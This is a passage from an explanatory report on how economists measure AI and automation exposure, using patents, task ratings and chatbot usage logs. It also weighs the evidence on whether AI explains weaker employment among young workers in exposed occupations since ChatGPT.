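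Regional evidence for France also conflicts. In *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (2023), Aghion and colleagues found that employment and wages rose in commuting zones that invested more in manufacturing equipment. According to Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, an earlier study by Aghion's group found negative regional effects on employment.

A direct test would apply the supplier instrument to robots alone, use the fuller list of French adopters, and measure employment at both the adopters and their competitors. With only 598 adopters, the estimates might be too imprecise to settle the question, but the teams would be studying the same machines in the same firms.

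## Measuring exposure from patents, tasks and usage logs

Customs records can show which firms import robots, but no similar record exists for most software and AI. Economists therefore often measure exposure instead of adoption. They compare a description of the technology with a description of the work, and score each occupation or industry by how closely the two match. The description of the work usually comes from O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. The description of the technology comes from patents, ratings of what AI can do, or logs of what people ask chatbots to do, and the choice of source affects which jobs appear exposed.

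### Counting verbs and nouns in patents

Michael Webb, an economist then at Stanford, scores occupations by comparing the wording of patents and job descriptions. He extracted 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 AI patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*. An occupation counts as more exposed if the pairs in its tasks appear often in the patents. This table applies a simplified version of the method to an invented medical job.

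| Task | Share of time | Pairs in the task | Occurrences per 10,000 pairs in AI patents | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret scans to diagnose diseases | 50% | interpret scan, diagnose disease | 20 and 40 | 30 |
| Record patients' histories | 30% | record history | 6 | 6 |
| Comfort patients | 20% | comfort patient | 0 | 0 |

Each task's score is the average for its pairs. Weighting the tasks by time gives the occupation a score of 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 16.8. This score is meaningful only in comparison with those of other occupations. Robot patents would contain more pairs about lifting and welding, so the same job could rank high for AI and low for robots.

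The method replaces guesses about AI with a count that other researchers can repeat. But the count measures how much inventors patent, not how well the machines work. It also treats a program that diagnoses diseases in place of a doctor the same as one that helps a doctor diagnose them.

### Why patent studies find both gains and losses

In *Benign Effects of Automation*, Mann and Püttmann (2023) define an automation patent broadly as one describing a device or program that carries out a process without human intervention, except to start and supervise it. They classified 560 patents by hand and used them to train an algorithm, which sorted all 5 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2014. On a separate test sample, the algorithm agreed with human readers 77% of the time. The share of automation patents rose from 23% in 1976 to 59% in 2014.

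Mann and Püttmann assigned the patents to the industries likely to use them and built a shift-share measure for American commuting zones. In a zone with equal employment in every industry, one unit of this measure is roughly the difference between 23 and 29 new automation patents a year. A one-unit rise increased the share of people in work by 0.36 percentage points over five years (standard error 0.125), relative to other zones, and services accounted for the whole gain.

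This result doesn't necessarily contradict the job losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo found in the same kind of area, because the two studies cover different technologies and years. Mann and Püttmann count office software and cash machines as well as robots. In transport equipment, where robots are most common, they too find job losses. The gains they find in total employment are statistically significant only until the mid-1990s, and from the 2000s they find significant losses in manufacturing. Acemoglu and Restrepo's study starts in 1990.

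The size of the gain is also open to doubt, because other patents have an estimated effect of −0.28 points per unit. Employment would therefore rise by less than 0.1 points in a zone that gained one unit of each kind. Mann and Püttmann suggest that companies file many chemical and drug patents to block competitors, and they report that the automation result holds when they don't control for other patents.

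The instruments are patents held by foreigners, universities and governments, whose research should depend less on the American labour market. But a foreign company that pays for a US patent probably hopes to sell its invention there, so American demand could influence its research.

In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) follow individual workers through US administrative records. They compare the text of patents with job tasks to separate labour-saving technology from technology that augments labour by making it more productive. Exposure to labour-saving patents predicts lower earnings and more job losses among all groups of workers. Where technology augments labour, employment and total pay rise in the exposed group. New entrants earn more, but people already in these jobs earn less, especially if they are older, white-collar or highly paid. This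 may be because their experience is with methods that the new technology replaces.

A study of places could therefore record a gain from the same invention that reduced the earnings of experienced workers.

*New Frontiers* (2024), by Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, also separates automation from augmentation. It measures automation by matching patents with the tasks that workers perform, and augmentation by matching patents with descriptions of what occupations produce. According to the summary in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* (2026), the paper found that new kinds of work add to employment particularly when innovations augment work. Mann and Püttmann's category covers both kinds of technology, so their average effect on employment could be positive even if every purely labour-saving patent reduced it.

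### What a text match assumes

Webb's score measures displacement only if similar wording means that the machine replaces the worker. Kogan and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of their work, *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (2021), that their text measure appeared to combine labour-saving inventions with technologies that require skills existing workers lack. Both can reduce a worker's earnings, but in the second case the employer may still need just as many people.

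Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested the assumption with job advertisements. They compared tasks within the same occupation, firm and year, and found that demand for the related skills later fell by 2% when a task's exposure to the firm's AI was one standard deviation higher. This is evidence that those AI applications substitute for labor, though the effect is small.

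Patents are also an imperfect guide to use. An inventor can patent a machine that nobody buys, and Mann and Püttmann assume that everyone in an industry can use all the patents assigned to it. They match patents with industries using Canadian patent officers' records of where inventions were likely to be used. About half a million of the 2.3 million automation patents are assigned to computer manufacturing, whose products include cash machines, while finance and retail receive few. That could understate automation in banks and shops, although Mann and Püttmann report tests suggesting that wrong matches do not explain their results. In *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, Kogan and colleagues keep only breakthrough patents, those that were both novel and influential. This removes many useless inventions but does not show which employers adopted the rest.

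The timing of adoption is also uncertain. Mann and Püttmann date each patent by the year it was granted and sum patents over five years to allow for delays. If firms took 10 years to install a patented machine, its effect on jobs would appear in a later period, and the regression would link that effect to newer patents.

### Rating what AI can do

To measure exposure to AI, researchers increasingly rate tasks or abilities directly. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in August 2026, describes several of these scores. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked online survey respondents whether 10 AI applications were related to the abilities that people need at work. Their score is therefore based on abilities instead of specific tasks, and a link between an ability and an application does not show that the application could do the job.

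Eloundou, Manning and colleagues ask more narrowly whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Human experts and GPT-4 rated the tasks separately. In the version of the measure that Anthropic uses, a task scores 1 if the model alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. Two other versions change the 0.5 to 0 or 1.

These ratings describe feasibility. Anthropic's "observed exposure" adds evidence of use from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of data releases that classify conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Software represents the meaning of each conversation and task description as a list of numbers, then assigns each conversation to the task with the closest numbers. Anthropic counts a feasible task as covered once it sees enough work-related use. It gives full weight to automated uses and half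 weight to uses in which Claude assists a person. It then averages across tasks, weighting each by the time workers spend on it.

The next table applies both scores to an invented pharmacy job.

| Task | Share of time | Feasibility rating | Use observed | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to insurers | 20% | 1 | Automated | 1 |
| Write advice for patients | 20% | 1 | Assistance | 0.5 |
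| Authorise refills | 30% | 1 | None | 0 |
| Check stock | 10% | 0.5 | None | 0 |
| Hand over medicines | 20% | 0 | None | 0 |
| **Whole job** | **100%** | **0.75** | | **0.30** |

Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills as fully feasible, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. Legal restrictions, the need for human checks or missing software can all keep a feasible task out of the usage logs. Across computer and mathematical occupations, the feasibility score is 94%, while observed exposure is 33%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no observed exposure.

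Anthropic sells the product whose use it measures, and other AI companies have similar commercial interests. Microsoft researchers built a score from conversations with the company's assistant, Copilot, and Eloundou and Mishkin worked at OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4, when they developed their ratings. Company logs contain information that outsiders could not otherwise obtain, but outsiders cannot inspect the private conversations to check how the companies classified them. It is not obvious which way commercial interests would push the results, since an AI company may want its products to look useful for many jobs and also want people to worry less about losing theirs.

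### The official categories

BLS combines five scores. Three measure theoretical exposure, including a second rating of tasks that GPT-3.5 produced using the Eloundou rubric, and two measure observed use, one from Anthropic and one from Microsoft. BLS converts each score into a percentile rank, then takes the median of the theoretical ranks and the median of the observed ranks. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 and observed ranks of 0.90 and 0.30 has medians of 0.80 and 0.60. A clustering algorithm then sorts 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure by grouping those with similar pairs of medians. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter, are in the top category. They include web developers and customer service representatives.

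BLS warns that the categories do not forecast job losses or distinguish automation from assistance. The categories are also relative, so they cannot measure the overall advance of AI. If AI became able to do twice as much of every job, the ranks would stay the same.

The theoretical scores are also out of date because they assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier. A task that AI could not do then still counts as unexposed, even if current models can do it. The scores do not account for bottlenecks between tasks either. For example, if a worker must approve every document, faster drafting may not speed up the whole job.

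### How far the scores agree

*AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found broadly the same employment results with five different exposure measures. Brookings agrees that those conclusions were generally robust, but points out that many occupations rank differently on exposure than on use. Several clerical occupations, for example, rank high on potential exposure but low on current use.

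Exposure scores often share inputs, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic's measure requires a task to pass the Eloundou rubric, and GPT-3.5 applied the same rubric to produce another of the BLS inputs. An error in the rubric could therefore affect all three scores. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that the ratings also depend on which AI model assigns them.

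Yin and Ogut compared usage scores with a survey in which workers reported whether they used AI at work. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put occupations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Different releases of Anthropic's data had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 with one another, but no platform score had a correlation above 0.41 with the survey. Despite the high correlations between releases, 42% of occupations moved to a different quartile of Anthropic's ranking over 14 months.

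Some of the gap with the survey may come from how conversations are assigned to tasks. Yin and Ogut cite work by Bick, Blandin and colleagues, who found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were assigned to "edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list this task. The classifier can treat a marketing manager and a student the same way if both ask for help with an essay.

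Scores that work in one country may also fail in another. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to rate 18,797 tasks in 124 economies, taking account of local conditions such as machinery and digital records. In low-income countries, 43% of the ratings changed from exposed to unexposed when local conditions replaced American ones. In 11 of 12 countries, the local ratings predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed industry scores did. This supports using the ratings to measure likely adoption, but the comparison did not examine whether the technology displaced anyone.

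### Usage logs and the reach of one platform

Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American jobs but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of its business use. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations. Programmers may use AI far more than cooks do, which a measure of adoption should capture, but they may also prefer Claude to its competitors. Researchers cannot separate these two explanations using one company's logs.

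To find out how much this matters, Yin and Ogut re-estimated one regression for American employment after the release of ChatGPT, changing only the platform data behind the exposure score. With the earliest consumer data from Claude, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with 0.12 percentage points less employment. With the latest data, the estimate was 0.22 points. Business data gave estimates with the opposite sign, but they were not statistically significant.

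The evidence that the estimates differ is less precise than Yin and Ogut suggest. They cluster their standard errors by state even though exposure varies by occupation, so they probably understate the role of chance, as the regional robot studies do.

Yin and Ogut also recalculate exposure as if each occupation's share of conversations matched its share of the workforce. The estimated employment loss then shrinks by 93% with the Anthropic-based score and by 42% with the Microsoft-based one. The occupations ranked most exposed become customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, instead of statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries.

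This correction probably removes too much. If programmers have more conversations because they use AI more, reweighting removes a real difference in adoption along with any preference for Claude. Yin and Ogut note that a score made up only of conversation shares would become a ranking of occupations by size, which may help explain the position of cashiers, who are numerous but rarely appear in the logs. The original and reweighted estimates are more useful as two ends of a range, and Yin and Ogut treat them that way. The true effect lies in that range only under further assumptions about which tasks users bring to the platform.

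Yin and Ogut's reconstruction may also exaggerate the problem in Anthropic's own score. They weight the feasibility ratings by conversation shares, whereas Anthropic describes a threshold that a task either reaches or does not. Extra conversations about a task that has already passed the threshold should matter less. The platform's reach still matters for tasks near the threshold, especially in occupations with few Claude users.

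### From exposure to adoption

Even a perfect exposure score would not measure the effect of adopting AI. Suppose adoption cuts a firm's employment in an occupation by 10%, and half the employers of exposed workers adopt AI, compared with a tenth of other employers. Assuming no spillovers, employment then falls more among exposed workers than among others by (0.5 − 0.1) × 10%, or 4 percentage points. If adoption among employers of exposed workers later rises to 90%, the gap grows to 8 points, even though the exposure score and the effect of AI on each adopter are unchanged.

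Surveys can separate users from non-users, but they usually include too few people to give reliable figures for detailed occupations. Hampole and colleagues combine adoption and exposure by searching CVs for the employees who build AI applications at each firm, using language models to extract what those applications do, and comparing them with the tasks of the firm's other workers. Two accountants can therefore have different exposure if their employers use AI for different things. The method misses firms that buy AI from suppliers, but its results closely track surveys of adoption.

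Hampole and colleagues find that the distribution of exposure across a job's tasks matters as well as the average. For example, two jobs could each have ten tasks that take equal time. In a customer service job, a chatbot does 20% of every task. In an office job, software does all of the expense reports and travel bookings but none of the other eight tasks. Average exposure is 20% in both jobs. The office worker can spend the time saved on the other eight tasks and may become more valuable to the employer, while the customer service agent has no unaffected task to move to.

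In their main estimates, a one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure lowers an occupation's share of a firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. An occupation with 10% of the staff would fall to about 8.6%. A one-standard-deviation rise in how concentrated exposure is in a few tasks raises the occupation's share by about 7.5%. A score that reports only average exposure, as most AI scores do, would be the same for the customer service and office jobs.

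Firms may direct AI at jobs they find hard to fill, so Hampole and colleagues use an instrument based on universities. If a firm has long hired from a university that starts producing more AI graduates, adopting AI becomes cheaper for that firm. The instrument combines this with how exposed each occupation is at other firms. It could fail if those universities also improved other skills that changed which occupations the firm needed. The study's first version instead used the growth of AI staff at other companies from which a firm recruits, and gave similar estimates of 14% and 8%. The similarity is reassuring, but both instruments depend on hiring networks and could share a weakness.

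The overall effects are much smaller. Within firms, employment in highly paid, highly exposed occupations falls by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed ones. But these occupations are more common at firms that adopt AI, and those firms also grow faster, so the occupations' share of total employment rises slightly. Food preparation workers lose share despite having little exposure, because their employers rarely adopt AI and grow more slowly.

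These are changes in shares, which must add up to 100%, so they don't show whether total employment rose or fell. Some of the growth at adopting firms may also have come from taking business from competitors. The adoption data end in 2023 and mostly cover earlier forms of machine learning, not the generative AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. A general-purpose chatbot could affect many tasks in the same job at once, leaving workers fewer unaffected tasks to move to.

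## Exposed occupations after ChatGPT: AI or something else

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment has weakened among young Americans in the occupations with the highest exposure scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported this from payroll records in August 2025 and last revised their study in August 2026. Economists disagree about the cause, because interest rates, remote work and the aftermath of the pandemic affected many of the same occupations in the same years.

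### What the payroll records show

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. They follow a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divide occupations into fifths using the Eloundou ratings.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations therefore ended about 19% below where it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (89 instead of 110 for every 100 workers at the start).

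Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. The records also show no widespread job losses, since employment across all ages combined grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth and 6% in the whole sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall among them barely changes the total.

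The decline among young workers came from reduced hiring. After 2022, they became less likely to leave their jobs, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Pay hardly diverged between these groups, although the records cover only base salary and omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that these findings are descriptive and do not estimate a causal effect of AI. Their sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

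### How the estimate changed

The first version of the study used data to July 2025 and reported a 13% decline. The next version used data to September 2025 and reported 16%. Both figures came from regressions that compared occupations within the same firm, which controls for anything that affects all of a firm's young workers alike, such as a fall in its sales.

The 19% figure comes from the simpler comparison above, which has no such controls. By that measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has since grown by 4 percentage points, not the 6 that comparing the headline figures would suggest.

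When the researchers improved the matching of job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations, the within-firm estimates changed more than the simple comparison did. The within-firm estimates still point to a decline, but their precision depends on which firms the researchers include. This weakens the study, because the within-firm comparison is its best protection against blaming AI for a slump that happened to hit firms with many exposed young workers.

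Firm-level controls also change the timing. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that the decline then becomes significant only in 2024 and that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. A later start fits AI better, since firms need time to adopt a new technology, but it also means AI probably did not cause the whole 19% gap.

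### What the controls change

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, controlling for rival explanations. Their estimates cover 22- to 25-year-olds at firms with records since 2018.

| Control added | Gap in employment growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
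| Remote work offered in job advertisements | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 points | 4.0 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, advertised remote work and degrees together | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Only the control for degrees changes the estimate much. When another control hardly changes it, the explanation being tested is not ruled out, because the control variable may measure it poorly.

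### Interest rates and the hiring freeze

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), by two economists at Google, attributes the decline mainly to interest rates. Vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out and just as the Federal Reserve began its sharpest series of rate rises in forty years.

They also doubt that firms could have replaced staff so quickly. By June 2023, almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened. OpenAI did not launch a version of ChatGPT with data protection for companies until that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

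They attribute the age pattern to a general hiring freeze, which automatically shrinks the youngest group, aged 22 to 25. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the youngest group, and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group falls from 400 to 300, or by 25%. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues replace the people who age out.

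This example shows how a hiring freeze unrelated to AI could produce the age pattern. If hiring returned to normal after one year, the youngest group would stay at 300 until the missing recruits would have turned 26, then return to 400, so the gap would hold steady for a few years and then close. In the payroll records, the gap was still widening in June 2026, so a freeze confined to 2022 cannot explain the whole pattern, although a hiring slump that lasted for years could.

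Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that exposed occupations are especially sensitive to interest rates. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the most exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity leaves the estimate almost unchanged, at −17.8 points.

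Both sides cite the same monetary policy research by Zens and colleagues, which uses data from before 2020 and mainly captures how interest rates affect goods-producing industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore poorly measure how the 2022 rate rises affected software companies and other employers of office workers. This makes the control a weaker test than the nearly identical estimates suggest.

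In the Census Bureau study *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Lee Tucker estimates that unexpected changes in monetary policy up to 2023 may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025. He finds no evidence that these changes explain the rapid fall in hiring in the most exposed industries.

Interest rates are also only one possible cause of weak hiring. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young workers' difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025 to an overall decline in job openings, and a smaller but meaningful share to demand for AI-related jobs, particularly for new graduates. Higher interest rates probably contributed to the early decline, but they do not explain well why the gap kept growing after rates stabilised and then fell.

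### A decline that began before ChatGPT

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance records to estimate the chance that a worker in a given occupation was claiming benefits. That chance is normally 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in others. The gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025.

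After ChatGPT's release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off. Frank and colleagues argue that if AI were the cause, the risk should have kept rising, because AI use was growing. They also find that the narrowing gap follows the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Once they control for the rate, the additional change after ChatGPT is no longer significant. However, rates began to rise only eight months before ChatGPT's release and stayed high long afterwards, so a regression cannot easily separate the effect of interest rates from that of AI.

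Unemployment claims are also a poor test of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. New graduates often cannot claim benefits, and a firm can stop hiring beginners without laying off anyone who would file a claim. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations could therefore fall in the payroll data without any rise in claims.

Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, which do cover new graduates. The classes of 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and these gaps opened months or even a year before ChatGPT. This is stronger evidence that ChatGPT was not the original cause. But the job records end in December 2024, so they cannot be used to explain why the gap in the payroll data kept widening.

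The payroll records also show an earlier decline. This table shows young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, with 2018–2019 as the starting point.

| Date | Relative position |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 |
| Mid-2020 | +13 points |
| November 2022 | about +1 point |
| June 2026 | −17 points |

Exposed occupations gained 13 points early in the pandemic and then fell 30 points from their peak, ending 17 points below their starting level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have ended around November 2022, when exposed occupations were back near their earlier position. If so, something else must explain nearly all of the later fall.

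Exposed occupations declined at about the same rate before and after ChatGPT. They lost about 12 points in the roughly 29 months before it and about 18 points in the 43 months after it, or roughly 5 points a year in both periods. If the earlier decline was a trend that would have continued anyway, the later figures show no additional effect of ChatGPT.

The right reading depends on why exposed occupations were declining before November 2022. If firms were correcting for excessive pandemic hiring, the decline should have stopped, but it could have continued if they had made lasting changes to how they train or recruit beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude from the length of the decline that structural causes are more likely than temporary ones, and name AI, disrupted education and remote work as possible causes.

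### Remote work

Remote work became common in 2020, which fits the early start of the decline. It could reduce demand for beginners if they need experienced colleagues nearby to learn the job. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Lambert and Schindler find that the link between AI exposure and employment changes becomes much weaker once they account for remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not find this in the payroll data. Using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, they still estimate a gap of 15.2 points. Exposed young workers also fell behind in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work is unlikely to be the only cause.

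They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The conflict therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements. They identify junior workers by the seniority of the role, while the payroll study identifies them by age. A 24-year-old in a senior role and a 40-year-old starting a new career would count differently in the two studies.

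National survey data give the remote-work explanation some support. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found some evidence that unemployment in summer 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work is more available.

The effects of remote work and AI may also be linked. Earlier research suggests that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, controlling for remote work could remove part of AI's effect from the estimate, and leaving it out could attribute to AI losses that were due to remote work.

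### Education as a confounder or a channel

Controlling for the share of workers with degrees roughly halves the payroll estimate, from 17.9 to 9.1 points. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, graduates never make up more than 35% of an occupation's workers.

A hypothetical example shows why the education control is hard to interpret. Suppose 80% of exposed young workers and 20% of other young workers are in graduate occupations, and that graduate occupations do 15 points worse than other occupations with the same exposure. Education then accounts for (0.8 − 0.2) × 15 = 9 points of the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers.

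If graduate occupations declined because the pandemic left students less well prepared, education is a confounder, a separate cause correlated with exposure, and the control rightly removes those 9 points. But if they declined because chatbots are especially good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, those 9 points are part of AI's effect, and the control should not remove them. Employment records would look the same in both cases.

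Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range. Sampling error widens that range further. The 95% confidence interval around the lower estimate runs from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 1, so it includes both the full original gap and no gap.

Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates gives mixed evidence. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, a split visible for workers up to age 30. Problems in higher education cannot easily explain this difference. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young workers declined overall, but exposure made much less difference. This would be expected if something other than AI had reduced demand for graduates, although few graduate occupations have low exposure,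 which limits the comparison.

The same uncertainty affects research at the Dallas Fed, where Atkinson and Yamco warn that education, or something else correlated with AI exposure, could explain the pattern they found among young workers.

### Hiring and graduates in Census Bureau data

Tucker's study avoids the main weakness of the ADP sample because it uses government records that link workers with employers across the economy. Those records do not include occupations, so the study compares industries within each state. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release but stayed stable in less exposed ones.

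Tucker finds that early-career employment in exposed occupations weakened mainly because of reduced hiring, which began immediately after ChatGPT's release. Hiring of young workers to replace people who had left fell abruptly relative to replacement hiring of older workers in the same industries. The association between exposure and weaker early-career employment appears in most sectors, so a slump in technology companies is unlikely to explain all of it. But when Tucker compares young workers with older ones, he finds some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

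The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but a normal rate can coexist with permanently fewer openings if the workforce has shrunk. Suppose an industry has 1,000 young workers and hires 200 a year, a rate of 20%. If its young workforce shrinks to 880, it needs to hire only 176 a year for the rate to return to 20%.

Whether reduced hiring explains the decline depends partly on which hires researchers count. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use the same government records. If they count only hires who are still employed at the end of the quarter, reduced hiring accounts for most of the net change. If they also count hires who leave within the same quarter, departures account for most of it. The fall in employment is the same either way, so these records support the hiring explanation less strongly than they first appear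 to.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a Census Bureau study of college majors, scores each major by the average exposure to AI of the occupations its recent graduates typically entered. It follows people into any job they find, including those outside their field.

*Graduating into Disruption* reports that after ChatGPT's release, graduates from the most exposed tenth of majors became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job shortly after graduating, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. Gioino (2026) reports in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022* that about half of the earnings loss came from moving to different industries, mainly lower-paid ones. The rest came from lower earnings within industries. The gaps shrank as graduates gained experience but did not close during the study period.

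This design helps with the education problem. Everyone in the comparison has a degree, so a general fall in demand for graduates cannot explain why some majors did worse than others. It helps less with problems specific to certain fields. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, points out that technology companies began cutting back before ChatGPT and that earnings in the most exposed majors had already weakened. He considers it increasingly likely that AI is making things worse, but notes that the study cannot isolate AI's share.

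A finding by Frank and colleagues seems to contradict Orr and colleagues' study of majors. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more material related to language models found work faster. But Frank and colleagues measured what universities taught, while Orr and colleagues measured which jobs graduates usually entered. A course could teach useful skills even as openings disappeared in the occupations its students usually entered.

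Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment by August 2026, relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Their result covers graduates of all majors, so it could miss losses confined to the most exposed tenth. It would also miss a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop, because that person counts as employed.

### The same gap in earlier downturns

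Meng and Chen tested whether the recent pattern is unusual by applying the same ranking of industries to the downturns of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44 in the 21 states with records for all three periods.

Their calculation takes the difference between exposed and other industries for young workers, then subtracts the same difference for older workers. The table shows employment changes in log points, which are close to percentages when the changes are small.

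| Group | 2001 and aftermath | 2008–2009 and aftermath | After ChatGPT, to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| **Relative decline of young exposed workers** | **−16.8** | **−19.3** | **−17.8** |

In the recent period, young workers did 22.5 points worse in exposed industries than elsewhere, and older workers did 4.6 points worse. The difference between the two age groups, shown in the bottom row, is about 18 points. It was almost the same in the two earlier downturns, so an economist could not tell from that row alone which period had generative AI.

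The rows above it show that older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in both earlier downturns, whereas this time their employment rose slightly, although the rise is not statistically significant. The recent gap also appeared without a comparable fall in employment in other industries. It is well outside the usual range for periods without a downturn, which runs from a relative decline of about 8 points to a relative gain of about 8. If a cyclical shock caused the gap, it mostly spared older workers and other industries.

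Meng and Chen also shuffled the exposure scores among industries at random. They almost never found a gap as large as the real one when they shuffled across the whole economy, but they did in about 12% of cases when they shuffled only within broad sectors. This makes it harder to rule out that the gap came from a problem that hit whole sectors, such as information or finance, although Tucker finds the association within most sectors.

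### What the age pattern establishes

Both the payroll and government records show the largest losses among the youngest workers. In Meng and Chen's industry data, the relative decline is about 15 points for ages 22 to 24 and 3 for ages 25 to 34. This is strong evidence that early-career opportunities have worsened in exposed jobs. It also counts against explanations in which demand for an occupation collapses and people of all ages lose their jobs.

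The age pattern could have causes other than AI, because remote work, disrupted education and any long hiring slump would also harm beginners most. Some of the people affected may also have left an exposed job soon after starting, rather than failing to get a first job.

The missing intercept is a problem here too, because comparing young workers with older ones hides any effect AI has on both. If AI made experienced workers more valuable and firms hired more of them, the gap would be larger than the number of jobs young people lost.

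Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a more specific test, using records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which AI mostly automates tasks from those in which it mostly assists people. A one-standard-deviation rise in automation is associated with 9.8% lower employment growth at ages 22 to 25, 3.6% lower growth at ages 26 to 30 and almost no difference above age 40. Assistance has no significant association with young workers' employment.

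Interest rates and remote work do not obviously explain that difference, so it is the payroll study's best evidence for an effect of AI. But the occupations that people automate with Claude may differ from the others in other ways. When Meng and Chen made a similar comparison with national survey data, the result pointed in the same direction but was imprecise and sensitive to earlier trends.

Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their workforce, and by less in states that use it little. This is also some evidence that AI contributed to the decline, but states with heavy use may also have more technology companies, so a slump in that industry could produce the same pattern.

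## Firms that adopt AI and firms that do not

Exposure studies show which jobs AI could affect, but they can't show whether the employers that stopped hiring young people had started using it. To find out, economists link records of firms' AI use to records of their employees. If AI is replacing beginners, their jobs should disappear mainly at firms that have adopted it, unless firms also cut hiring because of AI they don't yet use.

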